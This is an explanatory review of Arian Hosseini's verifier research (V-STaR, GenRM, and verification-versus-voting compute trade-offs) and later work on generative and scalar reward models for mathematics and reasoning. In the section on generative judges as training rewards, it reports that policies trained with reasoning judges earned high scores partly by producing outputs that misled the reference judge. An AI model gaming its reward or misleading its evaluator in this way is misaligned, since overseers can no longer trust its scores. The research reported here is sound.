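# Arian Hosseini's verifier research and what it implies for reward modeling and checking model outputs

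## Learned verifiers and V-STaR's use of failed attempts, 2021 to 2024

Arian Hosseini is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who trained at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He has led or co-written several papers on training language models to judge whether a solution is correct. The implications for reward modeling and oversight below are inferences from those papers' results, except where Hosseini and his co-authors state them.

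### Generators, verifiers and outcome labels

Sampling from a language model is partly random, so a model that solves a mathematics problem on one attempt may fail it on the next. Generating many attempts and choosing among them can therefore improve results. The generator is the model that writes the candidate solutions, and a verifier is a model that learns to judge whether a candidate is correct. A verifier is one kind of reward model, which is any model that scores another model's output.

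Training a verifier takes examples of good and bad solutions. The cheapest way to sort them is the outcome label, a right or wrong mark that depends only on the final answer or, for code, on passing test cases. (It ignores the reasoning in between.)

Best-of-N samples N solutions and keeps the one a verifier scores highest. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common final answer among the samples and needs no verifier. The usual baseline for both is Pass@1, the chance that one sampled solution is correct.

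Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained the first verifiers for school mathematics. They also released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that even the largest models of the time handled badly. They sampled many solutions from a fixed generator, labeled them, and trained a second model, called a scalar verifier because it outputs only a number, to predict the label. They found that verification improved more with additional data than fine-tuning the generator did.

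STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no verifier. In the loop described in *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the model writes one solution to each training problem, a program checks the final answers, and the model is fine-tuned on its own correct solutions before the loop repeats. STaR discards the incorrect solutions, which are a large part of what the model writes on hard problems. V-STaR tries to use them.

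### How V-STaR works

The procedure has six steps.

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the task's original training set. This gives the starting generator, G₀.
2. Sample 16 solutions to every training problem.
3. Give each solution an outcome label.
4. Add the correct solutions to the generator's training data. Add all the solutions, correct and incorrect, to the verifier's training data.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the enlarged generator data, and return to step 2 with this new generator.
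6. After three rounds, train the final generator, and train the verifier once on everything in its pool.

For code, the first round's samples came from a pretrained model prompted with three worked examples. *AdaSTaR* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for such loops, groups V-STaR with the variants that retrain from the base model each round. These variants also drop STaR's "rationalization", in which the model is given the right answer and generates reasoning to fit it.

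Repeating the process matters for the verifier as well as the generator. V-STaR's verifier learns from the mistakes of three successive generators, while Cobbe and colleagues' verifier learned from those of one frozen generator. A better generator tends to make mistakes that are harder to spot.

To train the verifier, Hosseini and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that other researchers had introduced in 2023 for tuning models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A correct solution takes the place of the preferred answer and an incorrect one the place of the rejected answer. The loss is

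L = −E [ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ], with r(x, y) = β log( V(y | x) / G₀(y | x) ).

Here x is the problem, y⁺ a correct solution and y⁻ an incorrect one. V(y | x) is the probability the verifier being trained assigns to the whole text of a solution, and G₀(y | x) is the probability the starting generator assigns to it. The value r is positive if training has made a solution more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant β controls how closely the verifier stays to the starting generator. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two r values into a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs.

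At the start of training, V equals G₀, so both r values are zero and the loss on every pair is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the correct solution while halving that of the incorrect one, the two r values become 0.069 and −0.069, and the loss falls to 0.626. At test time, the verifier ranks candidates by V(y | x), without dividing by G₀.

Each pair matches a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. The reference solution from the training set also counts as correct, so a problem with 6 correct and 10 incorrect samples allows 7 × 10 = 70 pairs. If all 16 samples fail, the problem still allows 16 pairs, because the reference solution can be paired with each failure. If all 16 succeed, it allows none, and the verifier learns nothing from that problem. The number of pairs peaks at 72 per round, on problems that the generator solves about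 half the time.

### Measuring Best-of-k

Hosseini and colleagues write Best-of-k for Best-of-N, because they use N for the total number of candidates. Earlier papers estimated this accuracy by drawing k solutions, checking the verifier's favorite, and averaging over several repeats, which is noisy and expensive. *V-STaR* replaces the repeats with a formula:

Best-of-k = (1 / C(N, k)) × Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) × αᵢ, summing over i from 0 to N − k.

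C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k candidates from N. The candidates are sorted by descending verifier score, and αᵢ is 1 if the candidate at position i is right and 0 if it is wrong. That candidate ranks highest in a draw that includes it and none of the candidates above it, which happens in C(N − i − 1, k − 1) draws.

Suppose a verifier ranks four candidate solutions, and their correctness from first to last is 1, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means correct. With k = 2, there are six possible pairs, and the verifier picks the higher-ranked candidate in each. It picks the first candidate in three pairs, the second in two and the third in one. It therefore picks a correct solution in 3 + 1 = 4 of the six pairs, so Best-of-2 is 0.67, compared with a Pass@1 of 0.5. A perfect verifier would rank both correct solutions first and score 5/6, or 0.83. This is also the chance that a pair contains at least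 one correct solution, called Pass@k. No verifier can exceed it, because a verifier can only choose among the solutions the generator has written.

### Results on LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA

The early 2024 experiments used Meta's LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are far weaker than current models. To reduce computation, Hosseini and colleagues trained small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of the full models. They trained on GSM8K for mathematics and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, for code. At test time, they drew 128 candidates per problem and used them to compute a Best-of-64 score.

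V-STaR scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in code than both STaR-style self-improvement and a verifier trained on a fixed generator's output. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter version with 64 samples per problem outperformed the base 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 with a single answer. If computation per sample is proportional to model size, the smaller model used about six times as much computation as the larger one, before counting the verifier.

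The gains carried over to other benchmarks. Models trained on MBPP improved on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, and models trained on GSM8K improved on competition mathematics problems from MATH. The MATH result is weak evidence because the test covers only 150 problems, all from the benchmark's easiest difficulty level and all with a plain number as the answer. At that sample size, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

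Other results show where the method's gains level off. Accuracy flattened from about 16 candidates onward. On GSM8K, the verifier stayed well ahead of majority voting up to 64 candidates, after which its lead began to narrow. A fourth round on MBPP added 0.3 points. Hosseini and colleagues also tried using a verifier in the training loop on MBPP to pick the 8 highest-scoring correct solutions out of 64 samples for the next round. They found no substantial gain, though they tried only one task and one sampling scheme.

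### What the failed attempts contribute

*V-STaR* opens with the idea that a model could learn from the differences between its correct and incorrect solutions. But the method uses incorrect solutions to train only the verifier, not the generator. The narrower claim to test is therefore that failed attempts help train a model that selects among solutions.

The headline figures are a poor guide to that claim, because the systems behind them do not spend the same effort at test time.

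| System | Generator's data beyond the original set | Verifier's data | How it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, 16 samples per round | Correct solutions, three rounds | None | One sample (Pass@1) |
| Majority voting | Same as STaR | None | Most common answer |
| Fixed generator with verifier | None | 48 samples per problem, one round | Best-of-64 |
| One-round V-STaR | Correct solutions among 48 samples | The same 48 samples, right and wrong | Best-of-64 |
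| V-STaR | Correct solutions, three rounds of 16 | All samples from the three rounds | Best-of-64 |

V-STaR gets 64 tries at each problem and STaR gets one, so much of the gap between them could come from the extra tries. Majority voting is a fairer control because its generator is trained on the same kind of data as V-STaR's and it draws the same number of samples, so the remaining difference comes from the verifier. V-STaR outperforms majority voting on GSM8K. In one problem from the paper, 20 chickens each eat three cups of feed a day, the flock has already had 40 cups, and the task is to find how much it needs at the last meal. The most common answer was 2 cups, from dividing 40 by 20, while the verifier picked a solution that reached the correct answer of 20. This control isn't available for code, because two working programs rarely match word for word and there is no final answer to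 count.

One-round V-STaR has the same sampling budget as the full three-round method and also learns from failed attempts, so comparing the two shows whether repeating the process helps. The three-round version performed better, and on MBPP the improvement across rounds came more from the verifiers than from the generators.

Hosseini and colleagues trained a scalar verifier on the same labeled solutions as the one-round DPO verifier. On GSM8K, it could not make good use of more than 4 candidates, and on MBPP, it fell behind the DPO verifier with more than 16. Both verifiers used LoRA adapters, so the result may not hold under full fine-tuning, but it suggests that much of V-STaR's advantage came from how the verifier learned from failures, not just from having them in the data.

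One experiment in the paper does show how learning from failures affects generation. A DPO verifier is still a language model and can write solutions, so Hosseini and colleagues measured how well it did so. Its Best-of-64 accuracy as a verifier rose sharply within 2,000 training updates, but its ability to solve problems got worse.

### Later evidence that generators can learn from wrong solutions

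Reinforcement learning offers a different way to train a generator on its failures. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts of the usual training signal separately, only rewarding correct solutions in one version and only penalizing incorrect ones in the other. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began with a Pass@1 of 63.2%. Rewarding successes alone raised it to 74.1%, and penalizing failures alone raised it to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% of PPO, a standard algorithm that uses both signals.

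The difference was larger with many samples. The untrained model solved 96.9% of the problems at least once in 256 tries. That figure was unchanged after penalty-only training but fell to 91.2% after reward-only training. This matters for V-STaR because Best-of-k accuracy cannot exceed Pass@k. Rewarding only successes resembles the fine-tuning that STaR and V-STaR apply to their generators, and Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that such training can shrink the pool of correct solutions from which a verifier chooses.

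Their analysis of the gradients explains the pattern. When a word appears in a wrong solution, the penalty lowers its score and raises the scores of the alternatives in proportion to the probability the model already gave them, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. Scores hardly change for words the model gave a probability near 1, such as grammatical ones, and the updates stop once the model no longer makes the mistake. The method needs a model whose most likely alternatives are good. Zhu and colleagues tested mainly Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics, and performance declined when penalty-only training ran for hundreds of steps. Combining the penalties with rewards at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline.

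Zhu and colleagues' result is compatible with V-STaR's, in which DPO training made the verifier worse at writing solutions. Zhu and colleagues penalized solutions that the current model had just written, whereas V-STaR's DPO verifier trained on a fixed set of solution pairs from earlier generators. That difference may explain the opposite outcomes, though neither paper tests it.

Hosseini later co-authored *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to imitate wrong solutions rather than avoid them. The team sampled solutions from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, sorted them by whether their final answers were correct, and fine-tuned smaller models on only the right ones, only the wrong ones, or solutions written by people. On GSM8K, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 29% after training on human solutions and 40% after training on wrong machine-written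 ones. On MATH, the scores were 17% and 19%.

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that machine-written text is closer to what the small model would itself write, so the model learns from it more easily. Consistent with this, the 2-billion-parameter model's MATH score rose from 17% to 20% when the large model paraphrased the human solutions. The second is that wrong solutions still contain many sound steps. Of ten wrong solutions from the large Gemma model that the researchers read, six had only minor faults. To test how much error a model can tolerate, they had the large model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. With a quarter of the data flawed, the small model still scored about as well as it had after training on human solutions. When all of the data was flawed, accuracy fell to 8%, below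 the 12% the model scored before any fine-tuning.

So the benefit comes from the correct parts of a wrong solution. When correct and wrong solutions came from the same source, training on the correct ones usually worked better. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number made from a few given numbers, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 36% with correct solutions and 16% with wrong ones. The exception was GSM8K, where wrong solutions did slightly better, but there were only 594 training examples of each kind.

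Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, report a bigger effect outside the training subject. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics solutions from a stronger model. Training on right or wrong solutions made almost no difference to its mathematics scores, which averaged 53.5% either way. On general reasoning tests, however, the model trained on wrong solutions averaged 66.2%, compared with 51.4% for the one trained on right solutions. An unfiltered mixture scored 65.6%, so removing the wrong solutions seems to have lowered the general reasoning score.

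Tian and colleagues had another model classify the errors in the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions. It put 2,599 under "Evaluation System", 195 under logical errors and 27 under calculation. If "Evaluation System" covers problems with the marking or the answer's format, as its name suggests, many of these solutions may contain little bad reasoning. In both imitation studies, a weaker model also imitated a stronger model's failures, so the results do not show that V-STaR's generator would have gained from imitating its own.

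How a solution fails also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from randomly chosen wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to write plausible failures. The finding fits V-STaR's case for repeated rounds, in which improving generators give the verifier harder mistakes.

### The later record of DPO verifiers

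V-STaR's preference for DPO over the scalar verifier has held up less well. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways to score answers with the same language model. An explicit reward model adds a small output layer that computes a score from the model's internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit reward model computes its score from the probability of the answer's text, as a DPO verifier does. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds with the same data and the same pairwise loss, on six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the better of two answers higher (guessing gives 0.5).

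| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Similar problems, different wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |
| General chat | Same distribution | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |

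Implicit models generalized to new subjects as well as explicit ones or better, but they handled changes of wording poorly. Rewording reduced the mathematics verifier's accuracy to chance. In a smaller test on statements of agreement and disagreement, implicit models ranked the original answers perfectly but got only about 2% right after paraphrasing, so they almost always preferred the wrong answer.

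The cause is that training an implicit model to favor a correct solution raises the probability of that solution's particular words. Another solution with the same meaning in different words may gain nothing and can even lose probability. An explicit model's score depends instead on the internal representation, where answers with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for one-word answers with the internal representations held fixed. In that setting, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 on words absent from training.

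They also rule out a popular explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to produce correct answers as well as recognize them. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but could not generate any valid ones. V-STaR's verifier had shown a milder form of this gap, improving at ranking solutions even as its ability to solve problems declined.

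The two papers disagree less than they appear to. When Hosseini and colleagues compared DPO with a scalar verifier, they changed both the loss and the source of the score, while Razin and colleagues held the loss constant. V-STaR's verifier also ranked solutions from the same generator family that had supplied its training data, so the wording at test time was similar to the wording in training. Its scores are therefore little evidence that it would work on solutions from a different model, or from the same generator after further training has changed how it writes. V-STaR drops the division by G₀ when ranking, but this is unlikely to help, since Razin and colleagues found the same weakness in implicit models without the reference term.

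Explicit reward models also separate the scores of different answers more widely, which earlier work by Razin and others had linked to faster progress in reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues found that their conclusions about explicit models also hold for verifiers that use the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. Hosseini and his co-authors had moved to that design in August 2024 with GenRM, which outperformed DPO verifiers.

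## GenRM and whether judges that write out their reasoning generalize better

Training a language model as a scalar verifier turns it into a classifier and leaves its ability to write unused. GenRM, the method introduced in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), uses that ability by training the model to give its verdict as a word and, in the stronger version, to write out its checking first. Lunjun Zhang led the paper and ran almost all of the experiments, while Hosseini was responsible for the scalar and DPO baselines. The team searched over more training settings for the scalar baseline than for GenRM, so poor tuning of that baseline is unlikely to explain GenRM's lead.

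### How GenRM scores a solution

In the basic version, the model reads a problem x, a candidate solution y and the question I, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I),

the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as its next token. Because this is a probability, the verifier can rank several solutions that it would all call correct. The training examples end in "Yes" after a correct solution and "No" after an incorrect one, in equal numbers. The scalar baseline learns from the same outcome labels and also takes its score from a single token, one reserved for classification. Without a rationale, the two designs are therefore very similar.

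The loss has two parts:

L = L_SFT(D_verify) + λ × L_SFT(D_correct).

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which falls as the model gives the target text a higher probability. D_verify contains solutions with their verdicts, and D_correct contains correct solutions for the model to imitate. The weight λ was 1/4 for school mathematics. Adding correct solutions improved verification on every task, but adding too many made it worse. Learning to verify with rationales also made the model better at solving problems, whereas V-STaR's DPO verifier had become worse at this.

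In the version with rationales, an instruction J, "Let's verify step by step", comes first. The model writes a rationale v and then answers the question:

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, J, v, I).

A single rationale can contain a mistake, so GenRM samples K of them and averages the scores:

r(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ p(Yes | x, y, J, vᵢ, I), summing over i from 1 to K.

Suppose four rationales for a wrong solution give "Yes" probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.03. The third rationale missed the error, but the average is only 0.25. Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 rationales per solution. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a scalar verifier needs only one pass per solution.

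### How the team made the training rationales

Training GenRM requires examples of good checking, which people did not write. One simple way to get them is to ask a model to check solutions and keep the rationales that reach the right verdict. Many of those rationales are still poor, because a guess between "correct" and "incorrect" is right half the time.

Zhang and colleagues therefore showed Gemini 1.0 Pro a reference solution while it graded each candidate, which made errors easier to locate. Any model-written solution that had reached the correct final answer could serve as the reference. They then dropped rationales with the wrong verdict. They also dropped all of a solution's rationales unless more than half agreed with its label, to limit the effect of faulty labels and of solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

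The verifier never receives the reference, in training or in use, but its rationales keep the same form. For many steps, it writes its own "Expected Answer" and compares the solution with it.

In one test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month. He also gets Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bought together. The candidate solution takes $10 as the normal price of the pair instead of each service, so it prices the pair at $8 and concludes that Tim saves 60 − 18 = $42. The pair actually costs 20 × 0.8 = $16, so he pays $26 and saves $34. The scalar verifier scored the wrong solution 0.999, while GenRM computed the $16 in its rationale and scored it 0.0015.

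GenRM can reach a correct verdict with a partly wrong rationale. In another example, a songwriter spends 90 minutes of a 7.5-hour job on editing, and the solution divides 90 by 7.5 to get 12% instead of 20%. GenRM found that error, but it also marked the previous step as wrong, even though that step's total of 7.5 hours was right.

### The 2024 results

The largest verifiers for mathematics were Gemma 2 models with 9 billion parameters, which were trained on GSM8K and used to choose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. On the GSM8K test set, accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4% with 16 solutions per problem. On 500 competition problems from MATH, it rose from 28% to 44.6% with 32 solutions per problem, although the verifier had been trained only on grade-school problems.

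As with V-STaR's headline figures, part of each increase comes from the extra tries, so a fairer comparison is with a scalar verifier choosing among the same solutions. On MATH, GenRM matched the scalar verifier's Best-of-32 accuracy with about 5 solutions, or 6.4 times fewer, not counting the rationales. When the team combined each verifier with majority voting, by adding up the scores of solutions that share an answer, the advantage shrank to 2.5 times.

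The same verifiers also chose answers to mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| MMLU subject | GenRM with rationales | Scalar verifier | GenRM's lead (points) | One solution, no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 91.1% | 90.6% | 0.5 | 80.1% |
| High school mathematics | 76.1% | 74.8% | 1.3 | 52.2% |
| College mathematics | 56.1% | 53.0% | 3.1 | 47.6% |
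| Abstract algebra | 53.5% | 50.0% | 3.5 | 37.9% |

GenRM's lead grows as the tests get harder, as we would expect if it generalized better. But the two hardest tests have only 100 questions each, so its lead there is about three questions. Most of the improvement over a single solution came from having a trained verifier of any kind.

The paper's most striking result comes from two string tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. The verifiers were trained on lists of two to four words and tested on longer ones. Average accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. A program wrote the training rationales for these tasks, so they contained no errors. The result shows what the method can do with error-free rationales, which are rarely available outside such tasks.

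### What the written reasoning contributes

GenRM's clear gains came from the rationales. Without them, it only equaled or slightly beat the scalar verifier, which fits the finding by Razin and colleagues that verifiers that score answers by the probability of "Yes" behave much like explicit reward models.

The written rationales could have helped by letting the verifier work through a solution at test time. They could also have helped by carrying information from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than the Gemma verifiers, while the scalar baseline was trained only on correctness labels. The experiments do not separate these effects. Reasoning at test time was not enough, since Gemini 1.0 Pro did worse as an untrained judge than the smaller trained verifiers, even with 32 rationales per solution. The quality of the training rationales also mattered, since the verifier was significantly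 less accurate when Gemini had written them without a reference solution.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, also use reference solutions to teach error-finding. Their teacher is the verifier's own model given the reference, so they don't need a stronger one. The verifier writes feedback without seeing the reference, and training moves its word probabilities toward the teacher's. A second loss term rewards correct verdicts. In use, the generator revises its solution in response to the feedback, for up to 20 rounds.

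With Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, this training about doubled accuracy, to 5.5%, on mathematics problems the model had never solved in 32 attempts. On problems it had solved less than a fifth of the time, accuracy rose from 20.6% with an untrained verifier to 27.4% with the trained one. The gains in science were larger. On the hardest science questions, the generator scored 1.5% alone, 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one.

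Plain fine-tuning on the teacher's feedback, which is closer to how GenRM was trained, produced no gain in these experiments. Wu and Raghunathan argue that a fine-tuned verifier learns to continue the teacher's text but at test time must continue its own, which soon stops resembling the training data. This problem may have affected GenRM less because it averages scores across 32 rationales and uses only the result.

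They also tested whether the written feedback, which a scalar verifier cannot provide, is useful apart from the verdict. They gave the generator perfectly accurate verdicts and varied only the text. Feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over simply telling the generator that its solution seemed wrong, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

### Performance on unfamiliar data

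GenRM's results on MATH suggest that generative verifiers transfer better to new problems. Later studies mostly support this, but they differ on whether the written reasoning is the cause.

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same general preference data. The scalar model was more accurate on 1,000 held-out comparisons from the same source, but the generative model was more accurate on 3,000 comparisons from a separate benchmark. The team calls this result preliminary. Their generative model picks the better of two responses without writing any reasoning, so written reasoning cannot explain why it did better on the separate benchmark. The team suggests that a scalar model overfits because its training task is too direct, while a generative model must learn from longer and more varied inputs.

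*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) reports a similar result for verifiers that check whether a model has translated a statement correctly into formal logic. On ProverQA, a dataset in an unfamiliar style, the best generative verifier ranked a correct translation above an incorrect one 96% of the time, compared with 53% for a scalar verifier trained on outcomes. But on another dataset, FOLIO, a simpler version of the generative verifier scored 60%, while a process reward model, which judges each step, scored 77%.

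The clearest evidence for written reasoning comes from critics, models that read an unfinished solution and estimate the chance that the generator will complete it correctly. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared scalar critics with critics that reason in text before giving a score from 0 to 10.

| Test data | Difference from the training data | Scalar critic's error | Generative critic's error | Reduction |
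|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

The errors are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The generative critic's relative advantage was at least twice as large on the two most unfamiliar datasets as on familiar data. Generative critics also improved steadily as they grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while scalar critics did not improve. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because a scalar critic gets only one pass through a fixed number of layers, while a generative critic gets another pass with each word it writes.

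Writing out its reasoning also makes a verifier vulnerable to errors in the solution it is checking. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, describe how a plausible wrong step can carry over into the verifier's reasoning, and give an example of a generative judge accepting a wrong solution. Their remedy is to check the solution both forward from the premises and backward from the answer, using a Python interpreter for the calculations. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that even verifiers that reason at length still had difficulty detecting errors from capable generators.

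### Generative judges as training rewards

When a verifier supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the generator (or policy) keeps changing in response to the verifier's scores, so ranking a fixed set of solutions better may not help much.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained generative and scalar reward models on the same preference data, adding written explanations for the generative ones. The generative models were clearly better at ranking responses. Used as a reward, a generative model raised the policy's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval2 to 31.4%, compared with 30.5% for a scalar model. In mathematics, the generative model did 2.2 points better than the scalar model with 3 billion parameters each, but 0.8 points worse with 8 billion each.

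The team attributes this to the score: after a model has written an argument for one verdict, it gives that verdict a probability near 1, so the reward no longer distinguishes a slight preference from a strong one. When they instead rewarded each response by the number of other responses it beat, the AlpacaEval2 score rose to 36.4%. Averaging many rationales, as GenRM does, would also produce intermediate scores, but their main comparison does not include this.

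Two other 2026 studies reach opposite conclusions about whether judges that reason before answering are better than generative judges that answer immediately. For creative writing, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed data at every size tested. But when the judges were used as training rewards, policies trained with answer-only judges reached higher peak performance in seven of eight settings. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two comparisons in three. Even among reasoning judges, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

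Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that reasoning judges gave a better training signal than answer-only judges for general instruction-following. Policies trained with answer-only judges received increasingly high scores from those judges while a stronger reference judge rated them lower. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with the reference judge, but partly by producing outputs that misled it, so their high scores are poor evidence of better answers.

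The choice of reference judge may explain the disagreement. Raychev and colleagues used a reference judge that answers without reasoning, while Liu and colleagues used one that reasons at length. In each study, the judges that shared the reference's format did better, so the results may partly measure resemblance to the reference. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own setup. They also trained their two kinds of judge with different methods. When they had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only side in 42, which is close to an even split.

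Evidence from tasks with checkable answers also gives reason for caution. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, reports that superficial patterns fool generative verifiers more easily than scalar ones. Language-model judges tend to be too lenient. On MATH, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A verifier's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of its robustness during training. One verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

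Generative models seem safer in training when something else supplies the reward. Shan and colleagues' critic only helps decide which parts of a solution deserve credit, while an answer check decides whether the solution succeeded. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with this critic and 50.4% with a scalar critic, but the generative critic took about twice the computation per step. Wu and Raghunathan gave the generator written feedback during training but rewarded only correct final answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped helping, this method raised the generator's accuracy on hard problems from 36.7% to 47.7%, measured without feedback. Feedback from an untrained verifier produced most of this gain, so the improvement came largely from practice at revising.

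Judges that write out their reasoning are therefore better for some jobs but not others. They usually rank finished solutions better than scalar verifiers do if they have learned to find errors in training, though a scalar verifier can match or beat them on familiar data. Their advantage tends to grow on harder or less familiar problems. This is the best-supported reason to use them, although most of the evidence comes from mathematics. They have no consistent advantage when used directly as a training reward. A developer choosing a judge for that purpose would learn more from a short training run, scored by an independent check, than from the judge's benchmark accuracy.

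## Whether to spend computation on more answers or on checking them, from 2025

The comparisons that favored GenRM gave every method the same number of solutions but didn't count the computation used to write rationales, even though the verifier might write 32 for each solution. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) instead gave every method the same total computation. Two of the paper's three joint first authors, Hosseini and Hritik Bansal, had also worked on GenRM.

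### Counting the cost of verification

A language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it generates. If a solution takes T_S tokens and a rationale takes T_V, writing S solutions and checking each one V times costs 2P(T_S × S + T_V × S × V). Singhi and colleagues used models of the same size for solving and checking, so they could simplify this to

C = S(1 + λV), with λ = T_V / T_S.

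C measures computation in units of one solution. Majority voting does no checking, so V is 0 and C equals S.

Their fine-tuned verifiers could write up to 2,048 tokens per rationale, twice the limit for a solution, so λ was 2. Generating four solutions and checking each 32 times therefore took 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 units of compute, as much as generating 260 unchecked solutions. With 32 rationales per solution, the verifier used about 16 times as much compute as majority voting to match its performance, because it needed a quarter as many solutions but each took 65 times as much compute.

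### What the cost-matched comparison found

Singhi and colleagues tried up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 checks per solution, and chose the final answer by Best-of-N. They used 128 problems from MATH, 64 from the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, and two years of AIME, an advanced high-school mathematics competition. Some verifiers were fine-tuned on rationales that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solution, and others were ordinary models prompted to check solutions.

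| Model | Verifier | Test | Computation to match voting | Best reported gain over voting | Computation for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted | GPQA-Diamond | Not stated | 2.5% | 256× |
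| QwQ-32B | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

In every row, voting was better at low budgets and verification at high ones. On MATH, voting with Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so beyond that point more computation could help only through verification. The individual gains are uncertain because the tests are small. 3.8% of 128 problems is about five, and 2.5% of 64 is fewer than two.

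*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) cites a finding that verification's lead over verifier-free methods widens as computation grows. This seems to favor verification more strongly than Singhi and colleagues' result does, but the two are compatible, since Singhi and colleagues also found that verification pulled ahead, though only at large budgets.

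Verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement over voting of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. Voting fails when the correct answer is rare among the samples, but a good verifier can still pick it out.

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than the prompted one to reach the same accuracy. Most settings needed at least 32 checks per solution for good results, which suggests that single rationales were unreliable. A verifier that made fewer mistakes would need fewer checks, so the 8-fold figure, which describes one model of that period, could fall as models improve.

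### Dividing a budget between solutions and checks

Even when a compute budget is large enough to make verification worthwhile, it still has to be split between generating solutions and checking them. For each budget, Singhi and colleagues found the numbers of solutions and checks per solution that gave the highest accuracy, then fitted curves to show how each number grew with the budget. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. If the budget rises 16-fold, the number of solutions should therefore rise about 4.9-fold and the number of checks per solution about 2.9-fold.

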